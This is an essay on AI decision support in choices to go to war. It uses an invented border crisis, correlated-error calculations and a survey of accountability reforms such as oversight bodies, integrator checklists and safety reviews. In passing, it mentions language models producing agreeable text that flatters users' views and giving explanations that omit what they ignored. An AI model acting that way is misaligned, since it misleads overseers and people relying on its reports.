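
In *Technology and tactics*, Assaad and Williams (2026) are less concerned about a leader following a machine's instructions to declare war than about AI subtly influencing the people involved, which is harder to trace. As far as they know, governments don't yet use AI decision support to decide on war, except indirectly through intelligence. If so, nearly all of AI's present influence comes before the decision itself, in the intelligence that informs it.

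### Six days at the border

In this invented version of the border crisis, the neighbour is moving army engineers and fuel to a flooded valley and plans no attack, but the government on the other side doesn't know that. Its intelligence service and its defence ministry each run a warning system. As before, each system detects 95 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of quiet weeks. An attack comes in one week out of 1,000.

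| Step | What AI supplied | Who could challenge it | Time they had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up, eight months earlier | Nothing yet; integrators chose thresholds, data sources and displays | The ministry's project board | Months |
| Warning, Monday | Two alarms within an hour | A watch officer | 20 minutes |
| Assessment, Monday | 60 reports selected from 3,000; a draft giving a 90 per cent chance of attack | An analyst and her manager | 6 hours |
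| Options, Tuesday | 40 options, cut to 3 | Military planners | A day |
| Legal advice, Wednesday | The same 90 per cent; estimates of damage | The attorney general | 4 hours |
| Political decision, Thursday | A one-page summary | The cabinet | 2 hours |
| Authorisation, Thursday | Nothing new | Opposition leaders, at a briefing | 30 minutes |
| Execution, Friday | Flight routes and timing | The commander | 9 hours |
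| Public justification, Saturday | A draft statement to parliament | Legislators and journalists | No limit, but after the strike |

The embassy's cable reporting the floods was among the 3,000 reports, but the ranking software placed it 212th because it didn't resemble the reports that had preceded past attacks. Reading every report at two minutes each would have taken the analyst 100 hours. The planning tool had also drafted an option to ask the neighbour for an explanation and send observers, but then deleted it because the staff had required every option to secure the border town within 72 hours. The cabinet chose to bomb the neighbour's fuel depots.

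In this crisis, changes early in the process would have affected the decision more than extra time at the end. If the cabinet had spent another day on the same page, ministers might have grown uneasy, but nothing on it pointed to a flood. If the cable had been among the 60 reports, the analyst would probably have written a different assessment. If the deleted option had survived, the cabinet would have had something it could easily try before bombing anyone.

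The cabinet could still have prevented the strike, and a minister who phoned the ambassador would have heard about the floods within five minutes. The software's upstream influence is therefore strongest when decision-makers have no independent source of information. Even those who have one need a reason to consult it. Müller and colleagues point out that a language model may explain its advice without listing the factors it ignored, so the explanation may not give them that reason.

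An invented case can't show how often this happens, since its mistakes come early by design.

### What two alarms are worth

The software that produced the 90 per cent figure in the draft assessment treated the two alarms as independent. But both warning systems used the same commercial satellite images, so one misleading photograph could set off both.

Let p be each system's error rate and r the correlation between their errors. If r is 0, an error by one system makes an error by the other no more likely. If r is 1, they always err together. The chance that both err is:

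P(both err) = p² + r × p(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that both errors would occur if they were independent, and the second is their covariance, the extra chance from a tendency to fail together. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) derives the general identity behind this formula and shows that when errors are positively correlated, assuming independence understates the risk that a system and its back-up both fail.

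With r at 0.5, the chance that both systems raise a false alarm in a quiet week is:

0.01² + 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.00505

That is about 50 times the figure for independent systems. The chance that both miss an attack is:

0.05² + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.02625

Both therefore detect an attack with probability 1 − 2 × 0.05 + 0.02625 = 0.92625. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of an attack after two alarms:

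(0.001 × 0.92625) / (0.001 × 0.92625 + 0.999 × 0.00505) ≈ 0.155

The cabinet read a figure of 90 per cent, but the correct figure was about 15 per cent. One alarm alone would have justified 8.7 per cent, so the second added little.

| Error correlation r | Both raise a false alarm | Chance of attack after two alarms | Both miss an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 quiet week in 10,000 | 90% | 1 attack in 400 |
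| 0.1 | 1 in 917 | 45% | 1 in 138 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 198 | 15.5% | 1 in 38 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 8.7% | 1 in 20 |

Two independent false alarms in the same week are so rare that a correlation (r) of just 0.01 doubles the rate of joint false alarms. Shared errors also make the absence of alarms less reassuring, as the last column shows.

There seems to be no public figure for r in military warning systems, but 0.5 isn't an extreme assumption. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained pairs of small neural networks to recognise handwritten letters or simple photographs. The correlation between the two networks' failures was 0.71 to 0.74 when they learned from the same images and 0.57 to 0.66 when they learned from separate ones. Changing a network's design made almost no difference. These systems were simple by today's standards, but the results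 suggest that a ministry should worry more about shared training data than about shared design.

Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how 71 language models answered multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

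Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 forecasting questions to GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average error correlation of 0.77, which is even higher and doesn't fit the formula. But Spiro measured each pair of errors against the same outcome, which raises the correlation. Two forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to every question would have a correlation of 1, although neither had made a distinctive mistake.

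*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) adds that models may agree more than expected simply because some questions are hard for all of them. The reason for the agreement matters less to a prime minister than to someone studying whether models are too alike, because a flood that confuses both systems produces two false alarms either way.

A third system analysing the same images would not have helped either. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) proves that, in groups of software agents that vote on changes to computer networks, adding voters without raising the number of votes required never increases the number of separate faults needed to mislead the group. At the border, one fault was enough to set off two alarms, and it would still be enough if the ministry bought ten more systems and acted on any two alarms.

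People's errors aren't necessarily independent either. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which programmers wrote separate versions of the same software, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Two analysts who trained together and read the same 60 reports may also make the same mistakes.

### Three kinds of complexity

Assaad and Williams explain why such errors are hard to anticipate. They imagine a system that detects departures from peacetime conditions, searches intelligence and news for anomalies, and suggests strategies to a leader. They identify three kinds of complexity in such a system, each of which could have caused a failure in the border crisis.

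Interactive complexity arises because the parts of a system affect one another, so a small error can spread and have a disproportionate effect. At the border, an image model labelled two flood-repair bridges as assault bridges. In response, the software that directs satellites had them photograph the crossing six times a day instead of once. Both warning systems added up the vehicles in every photograph, so the extra photographs made traffic appear to increase.

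Assaad and Williams use "software complexity" to mean that a model which learns from data can be hard to predict and its outputs hard to explain, particularly when the input is unlike anything in its training data. The defence ministry's model was trained on ten years of border records that contained no major flood. When its score rose from 0.2 to 0.7 overnight, the watch officer had 20 minutes to decide whether to trust it, and she couldn't see whether bridges, fuel or cancelled leave had caused the rise.

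An AI system may combine data of different ages as if they described the same moment. Suppose it has a report from an agent, two days old, of 20 trucks at a fuel depot, and a satellite image, an hour old, of 20 trucks at a crossing. If the trucks drove from the depot to the crossing between the two observations, the system could count them twice and display 40.

These categories overlap, since the figure of 40 trucks also came from two feeds interacting badly. But each failure produced a number that looked ordinary, and only someone who knew how the integrators had fitted the parts together would have had a reason to doubt it.

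### The people who choose the settings

Müller and colleagues describe integrators as working between developers, who may know little about war, and users, who may know little about software. Somebody must set an alarm threshold before a warning system can work in an operations room, though Müller and colleagues don't discuss these thresholds.

Suppose the integrators could set the alarm threshold at a score of either 0.3 or 0.2. The 0.3 threshold gives the error rates used so far, detecting 95 per cent of attacks and raising false alarms in 1 per cent of quiet weeks. The 0.2 threshold would detect 98 per cent of attacks but raise false alarms in 4 per cent of quiet weeks. Because attacks are so rare, it would add about 1,000 false alarms for every extra attack it detected. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what an alarm triggers, but the integrators at the border chose 0.3 without asking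 the cabinet.

They also bought one set of satellite images for both systems, because a single contract was cheaper. They gave ministers a display with one large number, and only the analysts' screens showed the range of uncertainty. Users often want this simplicity. Müller and colleagues cite an American military planning tool from 2003 whose users kept asking for one simple way to enter information and avoided the richer method the tool offered.

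Each of these choices was reasonable by itself, and testing either warning system alone would have found nothing wrong. A sound tool can fail because of how people use it. In 1942, the Japanese navy kept using the codeword AF for the same place. American codebreakers broadcast a false message that Midway was short of water, then read a Japanese message that AF was short of water, which confirmed that Midway was the target of the coming attack. Müller and colleagues blame poor integration, since better training would have taught users to vary their codewords.

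Integrators have less power than this suggests once a senior user takes an interest, so they have most influence over settings that nobody senior has noticed. A minister can overrule them, or dismiss those who work as consultants. Müller and colleagues warn that people in such a position may keep quiet about problems. Integrators also have few chances to learn what works. A company can test two versions of a web page on thousands of customers, but a cabinet has perhaps 20 members, who may leave office before the next crisis.

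Their choices can also go unnoticed after a failure. Müller and colleagues observe in their preprint that people usually blame "design faults" or "user error". An inquiry into the strike on the fuel depots might find that both systems met their specifications and that ministers followed the advice they received, but it might never examine who bought the images.

### Did the forecast change the choice?

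Leaders often decide on political grounds and look for supporting analysis afterwards, as Tony Blair's early promise to George W. Bush over Iraq suggests. This section has so far assumed that the cabinet is undecided. If leaders usually decide first, AI changes how they justify a war more than whether they choose to fight it.

Suppose the prime minister had decided a month earlier to punish the neighbour before an election. The two alarms gave her an opportunity, but without them she would have used the next shooting at the border. AI would then have made almost no difference to whether the country went to war, even if every entry in the table of the crisis stayed the same.

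Müller and colleagues argue that developers tune language models to produce agreeable and convincing text, which may strengthen what a user already believes. They add that politicians can override expert advice, as when the US Congress bought Abrams tanks that the army didn't want.

Spiro offers weak evidence that experienced people don't simply adopt a machine's view. On 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's release, forecasters on the website Metaculus moved in the direction the models predicted, but no further than would be expected from their movement towards the correct answer. But the study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it measured. It also compared forecasts from just before November 2022 with the first ones after January 2023, so it could easily have missed any influence that took longer to develop.

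Even a justification produced after a leader has decided on war can affect whether the war happens. The leader still needs the support of colleagues, legislators and perhaps allies, and an estimate of 90 per cent might persuade people who would have refused at 15. The leader also has to choose a date and a target, usually from options provided by staff. The political explanation therefore fits best when a leader has wanted a war for months and can order it almost alone. Upstream influence should be greatest when a government has no settled view and is surprised by a crisis, which is the situation warning systems are meant for.

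An investigator could tell the two apart only with records from before and during the crisis:

| Record | If AI shaped the choice | If the choice came first |
|---|---|---|
| Dated minutes, letters and calls | Leaders express an intention to strike after the forecast | They express it before |
| Questions put to the models | Staff ask open questions and keep every answer | Staff reword the question until the answer supports a strike |
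| Revised forecasts | The plan changes when the estimate changes | The plan survives a much lower estimate |
| Changes to settings | Thresholds stay the same during the crisis | Someone lowers a threshold after leaders show interest |
| Discarded reports and options | Leaders never saw them | Leaders saw them and rejected them |

An investigator would learn most from a revised forecast. If someone had discovered the shared images on Wednesday and cut the estimate from 90 to 15 per cent, and the cabinet had still bombed the depots on Friday, it probably had a reason other than the forecast. But it might have thought even 15 per cent too dangerous, so the investigator would also need the minutes.

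Dates alone could mislead. A prime minister who made up her mind in August may have done so because of a July assessment that software had also filtered. The records would have to begin well before the alarm and include the 2,940 reports that nobody selected and the 37 options that the planning tool removed. An agency has little reason to keep that material, because nobody used it.

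## Organisational reforms for accountable use

An inquiry into the hypothetical strike on the fuel depots would find that many people contributed to it, from the integrators who bought one set of satellite images for both warning systems to the ministers who acted on a single page. All of them followed procedure, and none knew about the flood. It is hard to say which of them should answer to the neighbouring country for the people the strike killed.

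### A gap or a surplus of responsibility

Many philosophers worry that AI can create a responsibility gap, in which it contributes to a harm and no person seems fairly answerable for it. Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* sets out their reasoning before rejecting it. On the usual view, people are morally responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what happened and could have foreseen it. The developers of a complex model often can't foresee its outputs, and its users can't control how it produces them, so there may be nobody who meets both conditions.

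*The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann, 2022) maps the debate over whether lethal autonomous weapons systems create a responsibility gap, as several authors have claimed. *Countering the humans vs AWS narrative and the inevitable accountability gaps* (2025) extends this concern to decision support. Software that proposes targets works much like an autonomous weapon until force is used. A person must then act, but it is uncertain how much judgement that person exercises.

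Large organisations had a similar difficulty long before AI. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called it the problem of many hands, which AIhub describes as the tendency for responsibility to spread over so many people that no individual seems accountable for the result. Sienknecht, in *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility*, attributes the gap in responsibility for decisions to use force to both opaque machines and many hands. The two causes need different remedies. Good records would show who bought the satellite images, but even perfect records might not explain why a model's score rose overnight from 0.2 to 0.7.

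Kiener thinks AI leaves too many people responsible, rather than none, as other philosophers have argued. He uses "responsible" to mean answerable, or having a duty to give one's reasons to those one has harmed. He holds that a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had a prior obligation to guard against it, even if she did nothing wrong. In an example he takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a careful lorry driver kills a child through bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be callous of him to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what he did and an assurance that he took care.

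To explain why, Kiener borrows an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If someone fails to do what she had reason to do, that reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing. Once the driver has failed to avoid the child, the next best thing includes answering to the family. If an autonomous lorry kills the child instead, the same reasoning applies to any software engineer, tester, compliance officer, interface designer or user who helped cause the death and had a duty to guard against it.

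Kiener admits that this argument isn't conclusive. The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, for instance where it would make sense for them to look back and decide differently next time. He therefore concludes that the lorry driver isn't answerable. At the border, though, the disagreement hardly matters, because the integrators chose a single contract for its lower cost and could sensibly choose differently next time. On either account, the integrators, the planners and the ministers all have something to answer for.

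A total gap in responsibility should therefore be rare. But spreading responsibility across many people also causes problems, because the neighbour's government would receive a dozen reasonable but partial answers, and nobody would have the job of combining them or correcting the fault. Whichever side is right, the practical remedy is to decide in advance who is responsible for what.

### Sienknecht's oversight body

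Mitja Sienknecht proposes proxy responsibility, in which one actor takes responsibility for the decisions of another that can't bear it. Parents do something like this when they apologise and pay for a window their toddler broke. In a ministry, designated people would be responsible for what a model contributed.

She proposes an AI oversight body to make this possible. Her brief for Erskine's policy report lists its members as experts in law, ethics and technology, people from civil society, integrators, developers and decision-makers. The body would sit inside the military organisation, at the same level as the existing departments, with strong links to the political, legal and economic systems. It would advise everyone who takes part in a decision to use force but would have no veto.

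Sienknecht claims only that the body creates the preconditions for holding individuals responsible, not that its existence closes the gap. It is unfair to make someone answer for a machine she has never examined and had no chance to object to. Membership of the body could give her the chance to do both. A government might have the body assign a named member to each system. The member would examine the system before anyone used it, state in writing what it was fit for, and add a note whenever its output reached ministers.

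In the border example, such a member would have been most useful eight months before the crisis. She would have asked whether the two warning systems shared any data, which would have led her to the satellite contract. During the crisis, she could have added a sentence to the cabinet's page saying that the alarms came from the same images and should count as little more than one.

Afterwards the proxy would answer for the machine's part, including whether that note was honest and competent. She couldn't fairly answer for the war, since she had no power to stop it. The prime minister would answer for that decision. This also keeps Sienknecht's proposal compatible with Erskine's recommendation that governments state explicitly that AI advice neither shifts nor dilutes the responsibility of political and military leaders.

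The membership is harder to defend. Sienknecht calls the body a mechanism for democratic oversight, yet it would belong to the military and include developers and decision-makers, who would be judging their own work. Excluding them would be a mistake because they know things that outsiders don't, but developers shouldn't vote on their own products. Giving outsiders a majority would also help.

Technology companies have tried comparable bodies. *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* contrasts Meta's Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, with a Microsoft committee that advises the company's leadership. Google announced an external council in 2019 but closed it about a week later because of opposition, largely to the people it had appointed. A defence ministry that chose outside members carelessly might lose public trust just as quickly.

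### Delay, capture, secrecy and blame

Would such a body take too long? Suppose it needs six hours to discover that the two alarms share their images. With half-correlated errors, the alarms justify about a 15.5 per cent chance of an attack that week. If the attack is equally likely at any hour of the week, the chance that it comes during the review is:

0.155 × 6/168 ≈ 0.0055

The risk of an attack during the six-hour review is about 0.6 per cent. It would have been about 3 per cent if the cabinet's 90 per cent estimate had been correct. The real risk could be higher, because an attack may be more likely soon after an alarm, but the army can disperse its aircraft and reinforce the town during the review. The danger of bombing a neighbour that plans no attack outweighs the risk of waiting six hours.

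Delay can cause other problems, however. The AI researcher Osonde Osoba describes a hypothetical case in which slow review procedures weaken deterrence by lengthening the time a state needs to respond. An enemy that knew the cabinet must wait 72 hours for a report might try to take the town in 48. Filler (2026) raises a moral problem in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*. He argues that responsibility must stay with the people who decide on force, but also that a commander who refuses AI may have dirty hands if it could reasonably have reduced civilian harm.

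A deadline would deal with most of this. If the body hadn't reported within, say, six hours, ministers could go ahead, but they would have to sign a statement that nobody had reviewed the AI's contribution. During a missile alarm, a president has perhaps ten minutes, which is too little time for a review, so the body could only approve the warning system and the procedure beforehand.

Capture by the executive is a more serious threat, and the United States offers a close parallel. Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to examine counterterrorism programmes, including secret ones. Its five members come from both parties. In January 2014 it reported on the government's bulk collection of telephone records and found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended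 the bulk collection the following year. In January 2025 Donald Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, leaving it without a quorum.

The board's members also held security clearances and read classified files, yet they published a conclusion that any voter could understand. A review body for military AI could similarly report in full to a parliamentary committee and in outline to the public, for example by publishing how many systems it had reviewed and how often ministers had overruled it. But because the government grants the clearances, it could exclude a critic by refusing to clear her.

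Australia better protects its Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, who can compel officials to hand over documents. The prime minister must consult the leader of the opposition before recommending an appointment, and the government can't dismiss an inspector-general merely for unwelcome findings. Sienknecht's body would need similar legal protection, and probably a budget that the defence minister couldn't cut alone.

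The last danger is that the body becomes a scapegoat. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, as the front of a car absorbs a collision. After a disastrous strike, a prime minister could point to the AI experts' signatures as proof that they had approved the model. AIhub adds that people in this position also do quiet corrective work that prevents most failures, and the AI then gets the credit for being reliable. The body might therefore look unnecessary even after catching many bad forecasts.

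Narrow wording offers some protection. The body should certify only that a model is fit for a stated purpose, never that a strike is justified, and it should publish its dissents when secrecy allows. Even so, a leader looking for someone to blame will find an official body more convenient than a computer, because proxy responsibility makes a named person answerable, and the leader can scapegoat that person.

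### What the other reformers want people to do

Sienknecht and her co-authors also propose a plan for the integrators. Müller and colleagues adapt ten "pillars" from earlier work on ethics in mathematics and apply them to a government that wants to use an off-the-shelf language model in decisions about using force.

| Pillar | What the integrator does |
|---|---|
| Initialisation | Asks whether to use the model at all, or an in-house model, or the existing procedure |
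| Diversity and perspectives | Finds out who built it, which cultures it handles badly and how much its users understand |
| Handling data and development | Looks for planted, fictional or forbidden material in the training data |
| Data manipulation and output inference | Fine-tunes the model and adds human checks for biases that remain |
| Interpretation of the problem and its solution | Balances reliability against ease of use |
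| Communication and documentation | Logs inputs and outputs, and tells users about changes and known weaknesses |
| Falsifiability and feedback loops | Demands reasons that people can verify, and slows responses if rival states' models may be reacting to each other |
| Explainability and safe AI | Compares the model's explanation with its internal reasoning, and watches for updates |
| Technical artefacts and processes have politics | Checks the model's country of origin and whose interests it may favour |
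| Emergency response strategies | Prepares an off switch, several independent human checks before an attack, and compensation for a mistaken one |

Most of this work should be done in the months before a crisis, and it addresses the unnoticed settings that made the border crisis go wrong. Müller and colleagues warn that if the integrators place too many restrictions on the model, a powerful minister may use the free public version instead, which is why they include ease of use among the pillars.

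The pillars have two weaknesses. First, an integrator who applied them separately to each warning system at the border could have approved both, because the fault lay in what the systems shared. Human checks meant to be independent would fail in the same way if everyone read the same page. Second, integrators lack the power to insist, so Müller and colleagues ask for research on this imbalance of power, minimum standards for the job and clear rules on who is accountable when something goes wrong. An oversight body would at least give an integrator somewhere to take a warning that her minister had ignored.

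In Erskine's report, Jenny Davis argues that governments should put "experts in the loop", meaning senior officers and intelligence specialists with deep knowledge of the subject, at the centre of decisions that use AI output. She rejects full automation, which she would prohibit for decisions to go to war, and she also rejects having mainly technicians check the machine. The experts would take basic training in AI and regular tests of their own competence.

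Davis's country experts would work at the assessment and options steps, where they could catch outputs that look sensible only to someone who doesn't know the country. A specialist on a neighbouring country, for example, would know that its valleys flood in spring. But experts also shared the mistaken belief that Iraq had banned weapons, and an expert who sees only what the software selected can't use all she knows. Küsters and Conradie found that in targeting, human oversight can exist on paper while incentives, automation bias and political resistance to accountability undermine it. The experts would need to see the reports the software didn't select, and to be able to disagree without harming their careers.

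Neil Renic proposes virtual-reality exercises to find out how much time people need to question an AI system. The exercises would speed up a simulated decision until the questioning stops, a limit he calls a suffocation point. A ministry could then design its procedures to run well below that speed.

Yee-Kuang Heng of the University of Tokyo proposes training the analysts and officials around the experts. His programme combines AI literacy with "futures literacy", practice in imagining several ways a situation could develop. He also recommends that Australia's net assessment staff, who compare the strengths of rival states, include a team to challenge AI-enabled analysis. Officials would get used to questioning AI output in quiet times so that they keep doing it in a crisis. He wants to prevent groupthink, in which a team and its software reinforce each other's initial conclusions.

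There is some evidence that training helps. In a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency funded from 2011 to 2015, volunteers who took less than an hour of instruction in probabilistic reasoning made forecasts roughly 6 to 11 per cent more accurate than those of untrained volunteers. The gain was modest, and the volunteers were not working under the pressure of combat.

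Teams that challenge the majority view have a more discouraging record. After Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise in 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a small unit to argue against prevailing assessments. According to Israeli press reports, its head warned about Hamas in the weeks before the attack of 7 October 2023, but his superiors did not change their assessment. Such a team can give leaders a reason to reconsider but can't make them do so, and they may grow used to its objections.

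Osoba deliberately proposes a less demanding reform than the others. He argues for a minimal standard of AI governance that every military organisation could meet, because even a limited programme may foster an "organisational culture of accountability", in the phrase Erskine and Miller quote. Senior officials would run the programme continuously, with regular exercises in which a red team, a group playing the enemy, looks for blind spots that the software has created. Osoba doubts that technical explanations of how a model works would settle who is accountable.

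Osoba's caution about delay makes the proposal easier to adopt, but also easier to satisfy without changing anything, since a ministry could fill in the forms and still buy one set of images. He is less worried than most about lost skills, which he regards as a consequence of useful specialisation between people and machines. That would hold as long as the machine kept working and someone could still tell when it had failed.

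Assaad and Williams propose that trained experts conduct a formal safety review before a ministry uses any AI decision-support system. The review could end with a decision not to proceed. If the ministry went ahead, the reviewers would document what the system does and what its users must do, and list the events that require a new assessment. In Erskine's report, they add that states should consider an independent regulator to make sure the reviews happen, and they suggest the control of nuclear technology as a starting point.

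Their proposal fits the flood case better than the others do. Reviewers who looked at the whole arrangement, rather than at one product, could have found the shared images, and "unusual weather at the border" would have been a sensible trigger for a reassessment. A review can find faults in how the parts fit together but, as they recognise, may be unable to test a forecast of war realistically in advance.

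Ashley Deeks's proposals cover contracts, alliances and the aftermath. She wants contracts to provide visibility into suppliers' data and training, which would help the integrators with several of their pillars. She also suggests that Australia test its systems against those of its closest intelligence allies, both in cooperation and as if they were enemies. A proposed American law, the Five AIs Act, takes a similar approach. Such tests address the failure in her case of the two competing drone fleets, but a state cannot arrange them with its most likely enemy.

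Deeks calls for a transparent review after an error, modelled on military inquiries into civilian casualties. Unlike the other reforms, the review requires no time before the decision, but it cannot prevent deaths from the first mistake.

All these proposals depend on records that show what AI contributed. Pfaff's marks on AI-assisted text, the logs in Müller and colleagues' pillars and Wei and Shu's control software would each supply some of these records. In the border case, a useful entry would also include a list of the 2,940 unselected reports, the unedited answer and the name of the official who passed it on. Software could save nearly all of this automatically. Erskine and Davis would also have governments revise their lines of accountability whenever a new system reroutes information, so that someone is still responsible for reviewing each entry.

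People can avoid logging by communicating outside the system that keeps the log. When the Pentagon's inspector general investigated the 2025 Signal chat about strikes on Yemen, automatic deletion had left only part of the conversation on the defence secretary's phone, and investigators also relied on the version The Atlantic had published. A rule that bans unlogged advice therefore needs penalties for ministers as well as analysts.

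### What existing bodies suggest

No government seems to have tested any of these reforms on a decision to go to war, so the evidence has to come from older institutions. The most demanding of these is American nuclear surety, the set of rules that keeps nuclear weapons safe, secure and under authorised control. Two qualified people must be present for any work on a weapon, commanders remove staff whose reliability is in doubt, and inspectors examine every unit. No accident with an American nuclear weapon has caused a nuclear explosion.

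In August 2007 airmen in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Nobody noticed for about 36 hours, because one crew after another had skipped a required check or done it carelessly. Despite strict rules, people assumed that someone else had already looked, and successive readers of a forecast may do the same. Nuclear surety also deals with a more definite question than a safety review would, because an inspector can see whether a missile carries a warhead but not whether a neighbouring country intends to attack.

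Reviews after the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 led to repairs, but each repair addressed only a known cause. After the first alarm, the Air Force moved its software tests to a site separate from the live warning computers. This did not prevent the second alarm seven months later, when a chip failed. Engineers then added checks to the messages that the chip had corrupted.

Civilian-harm reviews can find human causes too. On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon at first claimed to have hit an Islamic State bomber and admitted its mistake only after journalists challenged that account. The Air Force's inspector general then found confirmation bias and poor communication, and recommended that someone present be assigned to challenge the assessment. He found no violation of the law, and the Pentagon disciplined nobody.

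The review identified the failure that Heng wants to prevent, which is an encouraging sign that such failures can be diagnosed. Accountability was still lacking, because everyone had an explanation, as Kiener would predict, but the surviving relatives had no one who answered for the deaths.

| Reform | Cost in time | Fit with nuclear decisions | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI oversight body | Months beforehand, hours in a crisis | Can approve systems in advance; no use during a missile alarm | Indirect: the privacy board checked secret claims but proved easy to disable |
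| Ten pillars for integrators | Weeks or months per system | Good, before installation | The authors report use in industry and teaching; no trial on decisions to use force |
| Experts in the loop | Years of training, little in a crisis | Good, if they have independent data and enough minutes | Mixed historical cases |
| Training and a challenge team | Hours for basic training, hours or days for a challenge | Training fits; a challenge needs a slower crisis | Training modestly improved forecasts; challenge teams have a weak record |
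| Minimal governance standard | Little, by design | Good, before a crisis | None direct |
| Safety review and regulator | Weeks or months, repeated after changes | Good; nuclear surety is a model | Indirect, and it concerns weapons rather than forecasts |
| Contract terms and tests with allies | Months before use | Limited by the secrecy of nuclear systems | No public results on decisions to use force |
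| After-action review | None before the decision, months after it | Good after a false alarm | Reviews find causes; governments don't always act on them |
| Records of AI's part in advice | Seconds, if automatic | Good, if the log can't slow the warning | Strong that inquiries need them, none that they prevent wars |

Keeping records and reviewing shared data before installation improve accountability the most for the least time. An oversight body could also help a great deal, but only if the legislature is willing to protect it. A government with a weak parliament would probably do better to start with the records, which later governments could at least examine.

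### What governments have adopted and cut

The international texts on military AI aren't binding, and the Global Challenges Foundation's *GCF Risk report 2026* (2025) points out that no single body oversees the field. Accountable use therefore depends on each government's own rules.

The United States had some of the most detailed rules for AI in national security. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework that required agencies to appoint chief AI officers and governance boards, keep an inventory of high-impact systems and assess their risks. It prohibited agencies from removing human control over actions critical to informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions. It also prohibited intelligence reports based solely on AI output unless a warning made this clear to readers. Such a warning is a simple version of the record of AI use that reformers want.

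On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the framework. He soon ordered a review of everything officials had done under that order, which left the framework's authority in doubt. Four days after the inauguration he dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's independent testing office roughly in half. His department also moved that year to close the office running the civilian-harm plan that had followed the Kabul strike. Less than a year later an American strike hit the school in Minab. Nobody has shown that the office would have prevented the strike, but its staff would have been the natural people to investigate it.

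Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 set a goal of deploying new commercial models within 30 days of their public release and provided for waivers of requirements that aren't in statute. This conflicts with the kind of review that Assaad and Williams recommend. If a proper reassessment began at release and took six weeks, a model deployed on day 30 would be in use for 12 days before the reviewers finished. Congress, by contrast, used the defence authorisation act for 2026 to tell the Pentagon to set up a team to assess AI models and to develop a common framework for doing so.

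Australia published a technical standard for government AI in 2025, which Müller and colleagues cite as a sign that officials are starting to notice integration. But its general policy on responsible AI in government, updated that December, doesn't cover the defence portfolio or the intelligence agencies. Sarah Logan notes in Erskine's report that the inspector-general found many of the intelligence agencies setting up AI governance boards and paying attention to bias. She would rather include the security agencies in the wider discussion of AI safety than exempt them entirely, and she wants them to discuss accuracy as seriously as ethics.

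Exemptions of this kind are common. The European Union's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

Japan's defence ministry took a narrower step in June 2025 by issuing guidelines for research and development on equipment that uses AI. Officials sort projects by risk and give the high-risk ones a legal and technical review. This process would suit an armed drone well, but the guidelines might not cover a language model that summarises intelligence for the cabinet, because it is not obviously "equipment".

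In November 2024, Britain's defence ministry published a directive on dependable AI under which defence organisations appoint senior officers responsible for its use. Müller and colleagues call such documents promising early steps, but they also cite a critic who described this one as "a doctrine of process, not prohibition" and objected that it treats civilian deaths as a matter of trade-offs. The critic has a point, but process was missing in the border crisis. An officer working through a decent checklist might have asked where the satellite images came from, though the checklist would not stop a minister who read the answer and accepted the risk.
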